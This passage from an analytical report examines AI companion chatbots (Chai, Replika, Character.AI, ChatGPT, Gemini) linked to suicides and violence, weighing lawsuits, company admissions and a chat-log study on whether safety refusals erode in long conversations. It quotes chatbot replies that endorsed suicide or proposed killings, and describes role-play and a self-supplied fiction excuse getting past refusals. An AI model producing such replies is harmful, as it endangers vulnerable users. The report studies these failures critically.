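Thomas Rialan, a co-founder of Chai Research, told Vice that it would be wrong to blame EleutherAI's model, because "all the optimisation towards being more emotional, fun and engaging" was Chai's own work. He told De Standaard that the bots were meant to be friends and that the company had never intended to harm people. From Monday 27 March, the day before La Libre published, conversations that turned to suicide triggered a message from Chai urging users to seek help. The message appears below the companion's reply, as William Beauchamp, another co-founder, described it to Vice, and does not stop that reply from encouraging the user.

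By June 2023 Chai was also screening new characters, according to the safety framework that Lu and colleagues published that month. The company fed thousands of logged conversations into each new character, ran a classifier over the replies and discarded the character if too many looked unsafe. This is better than testing single messages because it checks how a character replies after a real conversation.

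The framework's measure of progress is much weaker. It is the share of words in users' conversations that are on a list of unsafe words, including words about self-harm. "But you still want to join me?" would probably score as harmless, while a reply begging someone not to kill himself may score badly. Chai's 2023 papers do not show what protections the app has today.

### How Replika chose its replies in 2021

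Chail's companion ran on a different system, and its makers have published less about it. According to Henriksen, Asadi and colleagues in *I tell him everything that I do*, Replika at first combined OpenAI's GPT-3 with a retrieval model, which selects a ready-made reply instead of writing one, and in 2021 the company moved to a generative model of its own. Its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, described a similar shift in *Creating Compassionate AI with Replika's Eugenia Kuyda*, an early 2023 interview with The Cognitive Revolution. She said that scripts and retrieval had once made up 90% of the product, and that generative models made up 90% by the time of the interview. She did not give the proportions for December 2021, so "That's very wise", which would suit almost any statement about a person's purpose, might have been a stock line or a new sentence.

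In the safety post where Replika admits that users' votes can teach its model to agree too much, the company also says that the model takes messages at face value. If someone types "I'm not good enough", the companion may agree because it fails to detect that the person wants comfort. Sarai's agreement with Chail about his purpose looks like the same fault, which requires no shared history. But Replika also says that the app can take the user's relationship with their companion into account when it chooses an answer, so Chail's romance with Sarai could have affected the tone of its replies.

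The timing is evidence against the idea that Sarai's refusals eroded over the relationship. In the year before it wrote the post, Replika fine-tuned its model not to condone violence. The post is undated but mentions ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022, so the fine-tuning most likely took place in 2022, after Chail's arrest. Kuyda said that the company had concentrated its guardrails on self-harm, suicidal behaviour and minors, while users otherwise had access to "unfiltered models". This would fit Sarai's replies, which objected to Chail's death but never to his plan to kill the Queen.

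De Standaard also mentions that a Replika chatbot told an Italian journalist in 2021 to kill someone, and that another journalist got one to advise him to kill himself. It doesn't report how long they had been chatting or how hard they had pushed. Still, a journalist trying out an app is unlikely to have built up a long romance with it, and the first reply came from the same product and year as Sarai's. A refusal that was never there explains Sarai's approval of the killing better than one lost during the relationship, though nobody has published a test of the model Chail used.

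### Whether either case supports erosion

Neither Chail's case nor Pierre's can support a claim of erosion, because that would require some sign that the companion had once been willing to object to the act it later approved. Sarai's reported messages contain no objection to killing, and the published excerpts from Eliza contain no objection to suicide. Public information about the two systems gives little reason to think that either model had learned to object reliably.

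Erosion would become a serious explanation if Pierre's logs showed that Eliza responded to his first mention of suicide with alarm and pleaded with him to talk to Claire, then some weeks later invited him to join it. Chai keeps records of users' conversations, so in principle it could look for such a change across many users. If it still has the old model, it could also run the new-conversation test properly.

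The relationship may have mattered a great deal even if it never changed how the model replied. Claire is convinced that her husband, Pierre, would be alive without Eliza, and the psychiatrist he saw occasionally thought so too. They may be right, because six weeks of agreement could have made Pierre more willing to confide in Eliza and believe what it told him. But that would not show that long relationships defeat safety training, because that argument depends on a change in the model.

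## When role-play carries a real intention: Sewell Setzer and Character.AI

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, Florida, had a companion on Character.AI, an app where people talk to characters that the company or other users have created. His companion played Daenerys Targaryen, a queen from *Game of Thrones*. When Sewell wrote that he thought about killing himself, it tried to dissuade him, unlike Sarai and Eliza in their published messages, but it later encouraged suicide. On 28 February 2024 he asked what it would say if he could "come home right now". It answered, "please do my sweet king", and he killed himself moments later.

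Most of the public evidence comes from the side of his mother, Megan Garcia. *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (Garcia, 2024) reproduces some of the chats and names Character Technologies (the company behind the app), its two founders and Google as defendants. *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (Garcia, 2025), given to a Senate subcommittee, contains much the same account, with later court papers attached. *A Teen in Love With a Chatbot Killed Himself* (Barron, 2025), an article for The New York Times Magazine, quotes further chats, some for the first time.

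### Ten months of role-play

Sewell began using the app on 14 April 2023, two weeks after his 14th birthday. He tried several characters, and by the summer he was talking to Daenerys almost every day. He also wrote in character, using names such as Aegon and Daenero. He told Daenerys that he was falling in love and couldn't imagine life without her. Garcia alleges that the app's characters also drew him into sexual conversations, although he had mentioned his age.

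Over the same months he left his school basketball team, fell asleep in class and kept to his room. A therapist who saw him five times in late 2023 diagnosed anxiety and a disruptive mood disorder, and recommended less time on social media. Neither the therapist nor his parents knew about the app. Chail and Pierre were in trouble before they had a companion, but Garcia dates her son's decline to the weeks after he downloaded the app. That order of events fits her claim that the app caused the decline, but does not prove it.

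Love stories like Sewell's are a normal use of Character.AI. For *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) collected the descriptions of about 5.8 million characters on the app, analysed 2,468 of them, and compared these with 2,078 Reddit posts by users. They found two prominent uses, intimate role-play and the exploration of fictional worlds, and Sewell's chats with Daenerys were both. Lines about longing, separation and reunion must be very common on the app, and nearly all of them are harmless.

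### What the companions replied when he named suicide

In September 2023 Sewell opened a new chat with a therapist character called "Are-you-feeling-okay" and wrote that he might kill himself. According to Barron, it replied, "Please don't." It described the happy times he would miss and suggested that he talk to family or friends or contact a suicide hotline. He answered that it really didn't understand.

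This exchange is the closest the case comes to a new-conversation test. The chat was new, the plan was explicit, and the reply was a proper refusal, so at least one character on the app could object. But it was only one reply, and a character described as a therapist has an obvious reason to mention a hotline.

The Daenerys character also objected when Sewell told it directly that winter, months into their relationship, that he thought about killing himself. It once replied, "I would never be able to forgive myself if you ended your life." Another time it wrote that it would die if it lost him. When he suggested that they could die together, it asked why he wanted to die. The court papers also contain an undated exchange in which Sewell writes, "I won't. Just for you, Dany," and tells the character not to hurt itself either. He seems to be answering a plea not to harm himself.

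Character Technologies argued in a court filing that the bot explicitly discouraged Sewell from suicide, according to Insurance Journal's *Teen’s Suicide Turns Mother Against Google, AI Chatbot Startup* (2025).

These objections count against the argument that long relationships defeat safety training. If months of affection had made the model less likely to object, the winter replies should show it. Sewell had been declaring his love since the summer, yet the character still argued against suicide when he mentioned it explicitly.

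One alleged reply points the other way. According to Garcia, Daenerys kept returning to the subject after Sewell had brought up suicide, and asked whether he had a plan. He said that he was considering something but didn't know if it would work or be painless. "That's not a reason not to go through with it," the character replied. ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides* gives a slightly different wording that opens with "Don't talk that way," which suggests that the reply was an objection with one "not" too many. Even so, the reply as written was not a refusal, because it told a suicidal boy that his doubts were no reason to stop. This is the best evidence in the case that the chatbot responded badly when Sewell spoke openly about suicide, but it is one reply and its meaning is unclear.

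A counsellor might also have asked Sewell about a plan, but would have done so to act on the answer. Garcia testified that the platform had no mechanism to protect him or notify an adult, and that the chatbot never told him that it wasn't human and that he needed a person who could help. Her account of the chatbot fits the published replies from Daenerys, although the therapist character did direct him to other people.

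Character.AI let users rewrite a character's replies and marked the rewritten ones as "edited". That mark appears on some of Sewell's chats, and Garcia could not tell from her copies what the model had originally written. She states that, to her knowledge, the screenshots in the complaint are unedited unless the mark is visible.

### Two readings of the last exchange

A coded plan is a real intention that a user expresses through euphemism or in the language of a shared story. For example, a woman who means to end her life might tell an AI companion playing a ship's captain that she will sail at midnight.

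Sewell used the phrase "coming home" in his chats. Late in 2023 he apologised to Daenerys for taking so long and promised that everything would be okay once they were together. The character urged him to get there as quickly as possible and "come home", and the conversation then returned to romance. According to Barron, across the chats Daenerys would try to dissuade Sewell if he typed "kill" or "suicide", but would encourage him if he wrote that he was trying to get to her.

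On 23 February 2024, Setzer's parents took away his phone after he talked back to a teacher. He found it five days later and opened Character.AI. He promised the Daenerys character that he would come home, and it asked him to do so "as soon as possible". He then asked about coming home right now.

The exchange is unremarkable if read as part of a love story in which one lover is far away and promises to return, and the other can't wait. Sewell had used similar words for months without harming himself. In the undated exchange, he had written that he would "keep living" and keep trying to get back to Daenerys, so getting back to her did not always mean dying.

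It is a goodbye if read as a statement of intent. Sewell could not travel to Daenerys, and he had written in his journal about detaching from this reality and "shifting" to Westeros, the world of *Game of Thrones*. In his last entry, he wrote 29 times that he would shift. Together with what he did next, the journal leaves little doubt about what he meant. But it was on paper in his bedroom, so no software could read it.

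The published exchange is also incomplete. In September 2025 the parents' lawyers cited another message that Sewell sent to the character minutes before he died, and called it the most significant evidence to date. The message is blacked out in the public copy of their brief. Garcia testified that she had not been allowed to see it either, because the company claimed such messages were trade secrets. If the message explicitly mentioned suicide, the last conversation was only partly in code, and the character's reply would look much worse.

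### What the history could have told the system

The chats themselves contained a good deal of evidence about which reading was right:

- Sewell had told two characters in plain words that he thought about killing himself.
- He had written that death would make him free and that he and Daenerys could die together, so he had already linked dying with being with her.
- He had called this world cruel and himself meaningless in it, in the same message in which he spoke of getting back to her.
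- When the character asked about a plan, he had said he was considering something.
- He had given his age.
- In the last exchange, a promise about the future became an offer to come "right now".

An ordinary reader who had seen all of this would at least suspect that Setzer was saying goodbye, and would read "please do" as an invitation. By the standard applied to Sarai, the reply endorsed the plan. Eliza's endorsement was clearer, because it asked Pierre whether he still wanted to join it only a few lines after open talk of dying.

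Read alone, the published lines from that evening look like a conversation between two people in love. If the winter messages had dropped out of the model's prompt, it may have contained only the romance and none of the warnings. Daenerys's prompt would not normally have included the September chat with the therapist character either, because that was a separate conversation. The company's records could therefore have held enough to recognise the danger even if the model's prompt did not.

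### Why checking one message fails

A filter that checks only the message "What if I told you I could come home right now?" has nothing to detect, because the message doesn't mention death, injury or distress. The reply doesn't either. A stricter filter would not help much, because it would also have to block all romantic role-play in which a user talks about wanting to come home.

Some arithmetic shows how much the earlier messages could add. Suppose that for every 100,000 such lines in love stories, one comes from a user with a coded plan. A clue from the history changes the odds like this:

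odds of a plan after the clue = odds before it × P(clue | plan) / P(clue | story)

Suppose that 90% of users with a coded plan have earlier mentioned suicide explicitly, against 1% of the others. That clue multiplies the odds by 90, from 1 to 100,000 to about 1 to 1,100. Suppose also that half of the users with a plan have spoken of death as a way to be with the character, against 1% of the others. This multiplies the odds by another 50, to about 1 to 22. All these numbers are invented, and the calculation treats the clues as independent, which they probably aren't. The second clue may also be weaker, because fictional lovers often talk about dying together. Still, at 1 to 22 a companion has good reason to pause the story and ask the user directly what he means, while at 1 to 100,000 it would interrupt almost everyone needlessly.

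Some of the people who built Character.AI had encountered this problem at Google. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had led work there on a chatbot called Meena. A former employee told Barron that an early version would list suicide methods if asked. The engineers fixed that, but euphemisms, which suicidal people often use, remained difficult to handle. Meena's head of safety wrote a memo on how the model should respond to suicidal users, and later joined Character.AI.

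A longer history can also make the danger harder to recognise. In Sewell's story, "come home" took on an innocent meaning over several months because it led to another love scene each time. Another love scene would therefore have been a reasonable prediction for the model to make. If the character's earlier pleas for him to come home were still in the prompt, the model could also have imitated them.

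### Three effects of role-play

Role-play can hide the user's intention, give the model a character who would agree with the plan, and make breaking character look like an error. Sewell's case provides stronger evidence for some of these effects than for others.

The evidence is strongest for hidden intention. Sewell was talking to the same character, in the same relationship, when it objected to his suicide and when it urged him to come home, but the wording differed. Affection was present both times, so it can't by itself explain why the character protested one message and encouraged the other. This evidence is weaker than an experiment because lawyers and a journalist chose which chats to publish. The reply about not having a reason to stop is also a possible exception.

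Hidden intention also changes how the argument's second premise applies, that the companion would have objected without the shared history. A history-swap test would put Sewell's last question to a character playing his distant lover in a new conversation. That character would almost certainly welcome him home too, and there the answer would be harmless. The test might find no difference between the replies, even though one of them invited a boy to die. In that case, the history would have changed what the reply meant without changing its words, and the model would not have objected even without the history. Most of the published evidence indicates that Daenerys still objected when Sewell stated the plan plainly.

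The evidence that the model was playing an agreeable character is mixed. Daenerys, as the model played her, did not want Sewell dead, but she was lonely and possessive, and asked him to stay loyal and ignore other women. A character like that will beg her lover to come home in almost any story. The role therefore gave the model a reason to oppose the plan when Sewell stated it plainly and to welcome it when he called it coming home. Experiments have measured how much a role raises the rate of harmful answers in general, and one family's chats can't show that.

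The case is also consistent with the idea that breaking character looks like an error, since a medieval queen reciting a hotline number would spoil the scene. All of Daenerys's published objections stay inside the story, such as saying she would grieve or never forgive herself, while the therapist character could recommend a hotline without leaving its role. But the same pattern would appear if the company had never taught its romantic characters to step outside the story.

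The complaint describes tests in which a tester for the family spent about two hours creating new characters and giving them firm instructions. One character was told never to kiss anyone, but it kissed the tester after a few exchanges. Another was told never to tell a story, but it told one as soon as the tester asked. Garcia presents these as defects in the product. They also suggest that the app's characters could depart from their descriptions quite easily, at least when that gave the user more romance or more story. The pressure against mentioning a hotline may have come less from the roles they were given than from a tendency to give users what they seemed to want.

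### Plain words in Texas and Kentucky

Coded language cannot explain every harmful reply on the app. Calvert's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct?* (2025) mentions a second suit, A.F. v. Character Technologies, which the same law firms filed in a Texas federal court in December 2024 over alleged harm to two other minors. According to the complaint, a Character.AI bot expressed sympathy for killing parents who limit their children's screen time.

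If the allegation is accurate, the reply itself contained the harmful idea, so a filter reading only that message could have caught it, however long the user and the character had been talking. Sewell had a plan and put it into the language of the story, whereas the Texas complaint describes a boy with a grievance about a household rule and a companion that raised the subject of killing. This is clearly a safety failure, but it is not endorsement, because the user did not raise the idea.

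Kentucky's attorney general sued the company in January 2026, and redacted passages of the lawsuit became public that October. They describe chats from 2025, the year after Garcia filed her suit. *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) summarises several of them. One bot allegedly insulted a user who was worried about their weight and told them to starve themselves. Another allegedly encouraged a user who had mentioned thoughts of self-harm to go further.

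The second of these is an alleged endorsement in plain words, not disguised as a story. Some of the other quoted replies are openly contemptuous, so a bot on the app could apparently encourage harm without showing affection. The circumstances of the chats are unclear, including the users' ages, though the state alleges that some were children. Without the earlier messages, the replies can't be classed as erosion or absent refusal. Oberoi could not reproduce the behaviour in October 2026, after the company had added crisis tools and restricted open-ended chats for minors.

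### How Garcia's lawsuit ended

In January 2025 Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case. According to Calvert, it mainly argued that the First Amendment protects the chatbot's messages as expressive content and that users have a right to receive them. It also argued that product liability law does not cover a service or intangible ideas.

On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed and removed just one claim, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. In her order, which Garcia attached to her testimony, Conway treated the app as a product so far as the claims arise from defects in the app itself rather than from ideas or expressions within it. She also wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the model's output was speech "at this stage". The family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies,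 Google, and Character AI co-founders*, present this as a conclusion that chatbot outputs lack the human intent that speech requires, but the order leaves that question open.

A judge deciding a motion to dismiss has to take the plaintiff's factual allegations as true. Conway therefore ruled that Garcia's account, if proved, could support her claims, without deciding whether it was true.

The trial was due in November 2026, but on 7 January the Associated Press (2026) reported that Google and Character Technologies had agreed to settle Garcia's case, along with others in Colorado, New York and Texas. The court papers did not disclose the terms, and judges still had to approve them. In late February the settlement was still pending while lawyers disputed their fees, according to Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. A settlement leads to dismissal without a trial, so no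 court has made findings about what the chatbot wrote to Sewell or whether it caused his death.

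## Chatbots that first discouraged harm: lawsuits over ChatGPT and Gemini, and nineteen users' chat logs

Cases involving ChatGPT and Gemini are better tests of erosion than Chail's or Pierre's, because Replika and Chai had done little to teach their models to object. OpenAI has trained its models since early 2023 not to give instructions for self-harm and to steer people who want to hurt themselves towards help, according to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). A Google spokesperson said the company designed Gemini not to encourage real-world violence or suggest self-harm, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*.

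An OpenAI test also gives a rough measure of how often ChatGPT refused in new conversations. OpenAI sent GPT-4o, which it launched in May 2024, one harmful prompt at a time, and the model scored 100% on requests for self-harm instructions. Edelson PC took the score from OpenAI's published report on a later model, GPT-5, and cited it in the *First Amended Complaint* in a lawsuit over the suicide of 16-year-old Adam Raine. The test covered only requests for instructions, so a model could pass it and still tell a user that his plan to die made sense.

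### Adam Raine and ChatGPT

Adam, who lived in California, began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 for geometry, chemistry and Spanish homework. By late autumn he was telling it about his loneliness and the deaths of his dog and grandmother. His parents allege that by March 2025 he was using it for an average of 3.7 hours a day, and that month he wrote that nobody else knew about his suicide attempts.

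ChatGPT had become a companion to Adam, though nobody had given it a character to play. It told him that his brother had met only the version of him that Adam let people see, but that it had seen everything and was "still your friend". Its memory feature, which was on by default, carried personal details from one chat to the next. Adam killed himself on 11 April 2025.

His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Their complaint quotes dated exchanges, so readers can compare earlier and later replies on the same subject. These are allegations, and the family's lawyers chose which lines to quote and where to cut them.

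| Subject | Earlier reply | Later reply |
|---|---|---|
| Adam's wish to die | 10 March: the part of him that hesitated was "worth listening to" | 7 April: his choice of a day to die "makes complete sense" |
| Telling other people | Undated, probably mid-March: gentle suggestions to reach out for help, after he wrote that he would kill himself that night | 27 March: it was "honestly wise" not to open up to his mother for now |
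| Practical questions about a method | 21 March: resistance at first, with crisis resources | 11 April: direct answers, which continued after he made the purpose clear |

The two replies about Adam's wish to die are the most useful to compare. On 10 March he asked whether ChatGPT would consider him suicidal, and said he had made preparations many times without going through with them. ChatGPT replied that this sounded like active suicidal thinking and sided with his hesitation, which was a mild refusal. On 7 April he wrote that he would like to attend the first day of school, see whether anything changed, and then kill himself. ChatGPT called this "symbolic" and compared his death to a story already written. An ordinary reader who had seen the conversation would take that as approval, so the reply endorsed the plan. Three days later Adam worried that his parents would blame themselves. ChatGPT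 told him that he didn't owe them survival and offered to help him write them a letter.

If the quotations fairly represent the conversations, the same chatbot went within four weeks from supporting a boy's hesitation to approving his timetable. No published record shows a similar change in Sarai or Eliza.

The earlier replies were not good either. In December 2024 Adam wrote that he found it calming to know he could kill himself if something went terribly wrong. ChatGPT told him that he wasn't alone and that many anxious people find comfort in imagining an "escape hatch", which neither approved of suicide nor objected to it. His parents also allege that by January ChatGPT was giving him information about methods, sometimes with crisis resources attached. If so, two months before it sided with his hesitation, it was already failing at something GPT-4o did perfectly in single-prompt tests.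 Four months of chats had come before January, so this failure could itself be erosion, but it doesn't look like a steady slide from good replies to bad ones.

Some of ChatGPT's later replies were still protective. On 27 March Adam wrote that he had tried to harm himself and felt fine, and ChatGPT warned him that he could still die. On 4 April it gave first-aid advice for another injury and suggested that he get medical attention. Like Sewell's companion, ChatGPT seems to have responded better to explicit danger than to a plan discussed as an idea.

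The second exchange about methods has a different explanation. On 21 March, ChatGPT resisted Adam's question for one message, then answered after he wrote that he was "building a character". According to the complaint, ChatGPT had supplied this excuse itself a little earlier, by offering to help if he was asking for a piece of writing. A stranger using the same excuse in a new conversation might have got the same answer.

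Edelson PC alleges that until May 2024, OpenAI's guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse outright any request for content that promotes self-harm. New guidance then instructed it to give users who raised the subject room to feel heard, and not to change or quit the conversation, while still not encouraging or enabling self-harm. In February 2025 OpenAI allegedly removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and instructed the model to take extra care instead. These changes came before the replies of 10 March and 7 April, so they can't explain why those replies differed, though they may explain why the first was so mild. A model update between the two dates could explain the difference, and the quoted exchanges don't rule one out.

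The Raines allege that OpenAI's moderation software, which is separate from the model, flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that the rate rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week in April. The software never stopped a conversation. It allegedly scored the last photograph Adam sent, which showed what he was about to use, at 0% for self-harm risk. As the conversations went on, the model's replies got worse even though the risk had become easier to recognise.

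### OpenAI's answer and the other suits

In a court filing in November 2025, OpenAI called Adam's death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT caused it. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company argued that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about suicidal thoughts going back several years. The complaint also quotes him telling ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about 11.

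Those hundred referrals could be strong evidence about whether ChatGPT's refusals eroded if OpenAI released their dates. If most came before the middle of March, ChatGPT discouraged Adam at first and later mostly stopped. If they continued at the same rate into April, it mixed good replies with dangerous ones throughout, and the lawyers' selection makes the change look sharper than it was. The complaint counts 213 mentions of suicide by Adam, so the total fits either account. Referrals may have followed about half of his mentions throughout, or nearly all of the early ones and few of the late ones.

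A history-swap test would be better still. OpenAI could send Adam's messages of 7 April to the same version of GPT-4o a few hundred times each after the chats up to 10 March, after the full history, and in a new conversation. His message about the first day of school doesn't mention suicide, so the test would have to include the message before it, which does.

The Raines filed in San Francisco Superior Court. By 1 December 2026, families and others had 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI there, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One of them, among three that Tech Justice Law announced in October, concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His father alleges that ChatGPT's dark philosophical discussions led his son to suicide. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*,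 he says that "flourishing" and its Greek equivalent, "eudaimonia", came up 32 times in three sessions. If that account is right, the harmful theme was an idea about life rather than a romance. Another parent, in CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, blames the chatbot's design for her daughter's death. State governments have also gone to court over chatbots, including eight in October 2026.

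### What OpenAI has admitted about long conversations

OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* on 26 August 2025, the day the Raines first filed their suit. The company wrote that its safeguards are more reliable in short exchanges and that, as a conversation grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In its example, which resembles the Raines' account, ChatGPT may give a hotline number when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later may give an answer that breaks the company's rules.

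OpenAI is best placed to describe this erosion because it can examine far more conversations than any outside researcher. Admitting a fault in its product on the day a bereaved family sued was also not obviously in its interest. Its account still calls for some caution, because a gradual technical fault is more comfortable for OpenAI than the Raines' allegation that it loosened its rules to keep people talking. But the company is unlikely to have invented a weakness that every later plaintiff could quote.

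The word "degrade" is slightly misleading, because the model's weights stay fixed during a conversation and its training can't wear off. OpenAI must mean that the model produces unsafe replies more often when the prompt contains a long exchange. It gives no figures for how much more often this happens or how long the exchange has to be, and it doesn't explain why it happens or say which models it had found the problem in.

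The admission also attributes the problem to the length of the conversation, without mentioning affection or role-play. If length is the cause, someone who had spent 500 messages arguing about tax law could encounter the same problem when they mentioned wanting to die. The admission therefore supports the premise that, for at least some ChatGPT users, a companion would have objected without the shared history, but it doesn't support the premise that intimacy made the difference.

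In the same post, OpenAI said the model may also respond badly when someone expresses suicidal intent in one chat and later opens another, because it knows too little about them. The company was researching how to carry the warning over to the new chat. It also acknowledged that its classifiers sometimes underestimate how serious a message is and fail to block content that they should. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* announced further updates for cases where danger appears gradually.

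In the report on GPT-5, GPT-4o scored 73.5% on self-harm instructions in OpenAI's tests of multi-turn dialogues, compared with 100% on single prompts. The Raines' lawyers present this gap as proof that OpenAI had tested the model in the wrong way. They may be right, but the gap measures the effect of conversation length only if both tests used the same requests. If the longer dialogues also contained harder requests, part of the drop would have appeared with single prompts too. Isolating the effect of length requires experiments that keep the request the same and vary only the conversation before it.

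### Jonathan Gavalas and Gemini

Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, killed himself after about two months of conversations with Gemini. The lawsuit over his death alleges that Gemini directed him to cause a "catastrophic accident" near Miami's international airport and leave no records or witnesses (O'Brien, 2026). Bloomberg Government reports that he scouted a possible violent mission before he died, and that his father, Joel Gavalas, describes the end as a "four-day descent into violent missions and coached suicide". The complaint alleges that Gemini called the final mission "transference" and promised Jonathan that he could "cross over" from his physical form.

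That promise resembles Eliza's talk of paradise and Sarai's of reunion in death. A companion that tells a man they can stay together after he leaves his body is inviting him to die, even though "transference" and "cross over" are not explicit terms for death.

The airport mission is different because Joel Gavalas alleges that the idea came from Gemini. If so, the chatbot did something worse than endorse a plan, and the argument about eroded refusals doesn't quite describe it. A model can reliably object when a user announces a violent plan and still write one into a story it is improvising. Training on harmful requests might not prevent this, because the user never makes one.

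Google says Gemini told Jonathan it was an AI and referred him to a crisis hotline many times. The complaint alleges that Google designed Gemini "to never break character". These accounts can't both be entirely true, because saying it was an AI and giving him a hotline number would have broken character. But Gemini could have left the spy story several times and returned to it each time. In that case its refusals were real, but each lasted only one message.

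Erosion would require the referrals to come mostly early and the missions late. A sudden turn in the last four days of a two-month relationship would fit that pattern, but it would also fit a man whose delusions were getting worse and whose messages would have drawn strange replies from the model on any day. Google said the referrals happened "many times" but gave no dates, so the case doesn't show whether they came before the alleged late invitation.

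Joel Gavalas filed the suit on 4 March 2026 in federal court in the Northern District of California, according to AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC*. Bloomberg Government described it as apparently the first wrongful death suit over Gemini. His claims about what Gemini wrote remain allegations.

### Nineteen users' chat logs

Lawsuits quote chat messages that one side selected, while *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) uses whole logs. Nineteen people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, or whose cases had been in the news, contributed 391,562 messages from 4,761 conversations. Many came from a support group for people with such experiences. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o. The median conversation had 14 messages, and the longest had 5,067.

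The researchers defined 28 kinds of message, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts or a chatbot discouraging violence. A language model scored from 0 to 10 how well each message fitted a definition, and the score had to reach a cutoff for the message to count. To check the results, human raters judged 560 messages, with three raters per message, and the model agreed with their majority 77.9% of the time. Two of the researchers also read every message the model had flagged as expressing a user's suicidal or violent thoughts, and kept 69 of 81 suicidal messages and 82 of 133 violent ones.

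They then looked at what the chatbot did within the next three messages. The categories overlap, because a chatbot can acknowledge someone's pain and discourage suicide in the same reply.

| What the chatbot did | After a suicidal message (69) | After a violent message (82) |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the feelings | 66.2% | 59.6% |
| Discouraged the harm | 56.4% | 16.7% |
| Encouraged or helped with the harm | 9.9% | 33.3% |

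One user believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend, and wrote that he would find a way to kill the people responsible or die trying. The chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect her first. If he still wanted to "burn them" afterwards, it said, he should do it with her beside him as "retribution incarnate". Suggesting a delay might have saved lives, but the chatbot also approved of the killing and presented it as part of the couple's romance.

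Chatbots objected to suicide far more often than to violence. All 19 participants had expressed affection for their chatbots, so the difference is hard to explain if affection weakens every refusal equally. Developers may have trained the models more thoroughly on suicide, as Replika had concentrated its safeguards on self-harm. Or the violent messages may have been stranger or more theatrical, so the models were more likely to treat them as fiction. The sample is too small to decide between these explanations. Only three participants sent five or more suicidal messages, and only two sent five or more violent ones, so the percentages come largely from a few people's chats.

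### Why the study gives two figures for violence

The published paper gives two different rates for its most alarming result, the chatbot's encouragement of violence. According to the figure caption, the chatbot encouraged the user after 33.3% of violent messages, but the main text gives 17% for encouraging or facilitating violence. The rates can't refer to two different behaviours, because the appendix has a single definition that covers both suggesting violence and helping with it.

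The appendix also explains how the researchers calculated the percentages. They adjusted each one slightly towards the rate they would expect anywhere in the logs, so that a handful of cases could not produce an extreme result:

estimate = (s + 2b) / (n + 2)

Here n is the number of violent messages, s is the number of those followed within three messages by the reply in question, and b is the chance that any three messages contain such a reply. For these replies, b is close to zero. With n = 82, an estimate of 33.3% corresponds to s = 28, because 28/84 = 33.3%, and the 16.7% for discouraging violence corresponds to s = 14.

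Without the adjustment, the rate at which chatbots discouraged violence is 14 out of 82, or 17.1%. The 17% in the text matches this rate with or without the adjustment, so the text most likely gives the figure for the wrong behaviour. The study's online summary supports this explanation, since it gives 33.3% for "encouraged or facilitated" and doesn't mention 17%. The 17% could also come from a stricter count, such as one of immediate replies only, but the paper doesn't describe one.

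A larger reason to be careful with the 33.3% is that the researchers checked the users' violent messages by hand but relied on the language model's labels for the chatbots' replies. When human raters examined ten messages that the model had labelled as facilitating violence, a majority agreed with only three of the labels. A majority also agreed with three of ten labels for discouraging violence, three of ten for facilitating self-harm, and seven of ten for discouraging self-harm. The labels may well be more accurate just after a user has threatened someone, when the meaning is clearer. If they are not, the true rate of encouraging violence would be nearer 10% than 33%, and the rate of discouraging it would be about 5%.

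The 9.9% figure can also leave out dangerous replies, because a user's message counts as suicidal only if it contains an explicit statement. Sewell's offer to come home would not have qualified, so a chatbot that welcomed a coded plan like his would not be counted.

### What the logs leave open

These percentages don't measure how often chatbots encourage suicide or violence among users in general, because Moore and colleagues looked for people whom chatbots had harmed. They describe the sample as unrepresentative themselves. It does show that models with safety training sometimes encouraged harm in real conversations that were not part of any lawsuit.

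These figures don't show whether the chatbots' discouragement weakened over time, because they pool early and late messages. A score of about 56% could come from a chatbot that always discouraged suicide in January and never did in June, or from one that discouraged it slightly more than half the time throughout. Splitting the 69 messages by date, and by how much affection came before them, could begin to show the difference, although with so few users the result would be fragile. The later *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) measures such behaviour in chatbots directly.

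The study's main finding about intimacy concerns length. After a message in which either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. It is tempting to conclude that romance keeps people talking. But the researchers compared messages at the same relative position, f, which runs from 0 at the start of a conversation to 1 at the end. In a conversation of L messages, the number still to come is

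remaining = (1 − f) × L

At the same fraction of the way through, a longer conversation has more messages left. For example, the halfway point leaves 500 messages in a conversation of 1,000 but only 10 in a conversation of 20. If romance is more common in long conversations for any reason, this method will find that romantic messages predict many remaining messages, even if romance didn't keep anyone talking.

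At least one participant's long conversations seem to have come before the romance. This user wrote a screenplay with the chatbot at great length, became attached to a recurring character, had the chatbot play that character, and developed romantic feelings after it produced love letters. Other users may have kept chatting because of the romance. Loneliness might also make a person both write more messages and fall in love more easily, without either causing the other.

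## Do failures become more likely as a conversation grows?

OpenAI wrote that its safeguards become less reliable in long conversations but gave no figures. Several research groups have tried to measure the effect by having one language model play the user and talk to another. They often find more harmful replies in longer conversations, but this can mean two different things, depending on what they counted.

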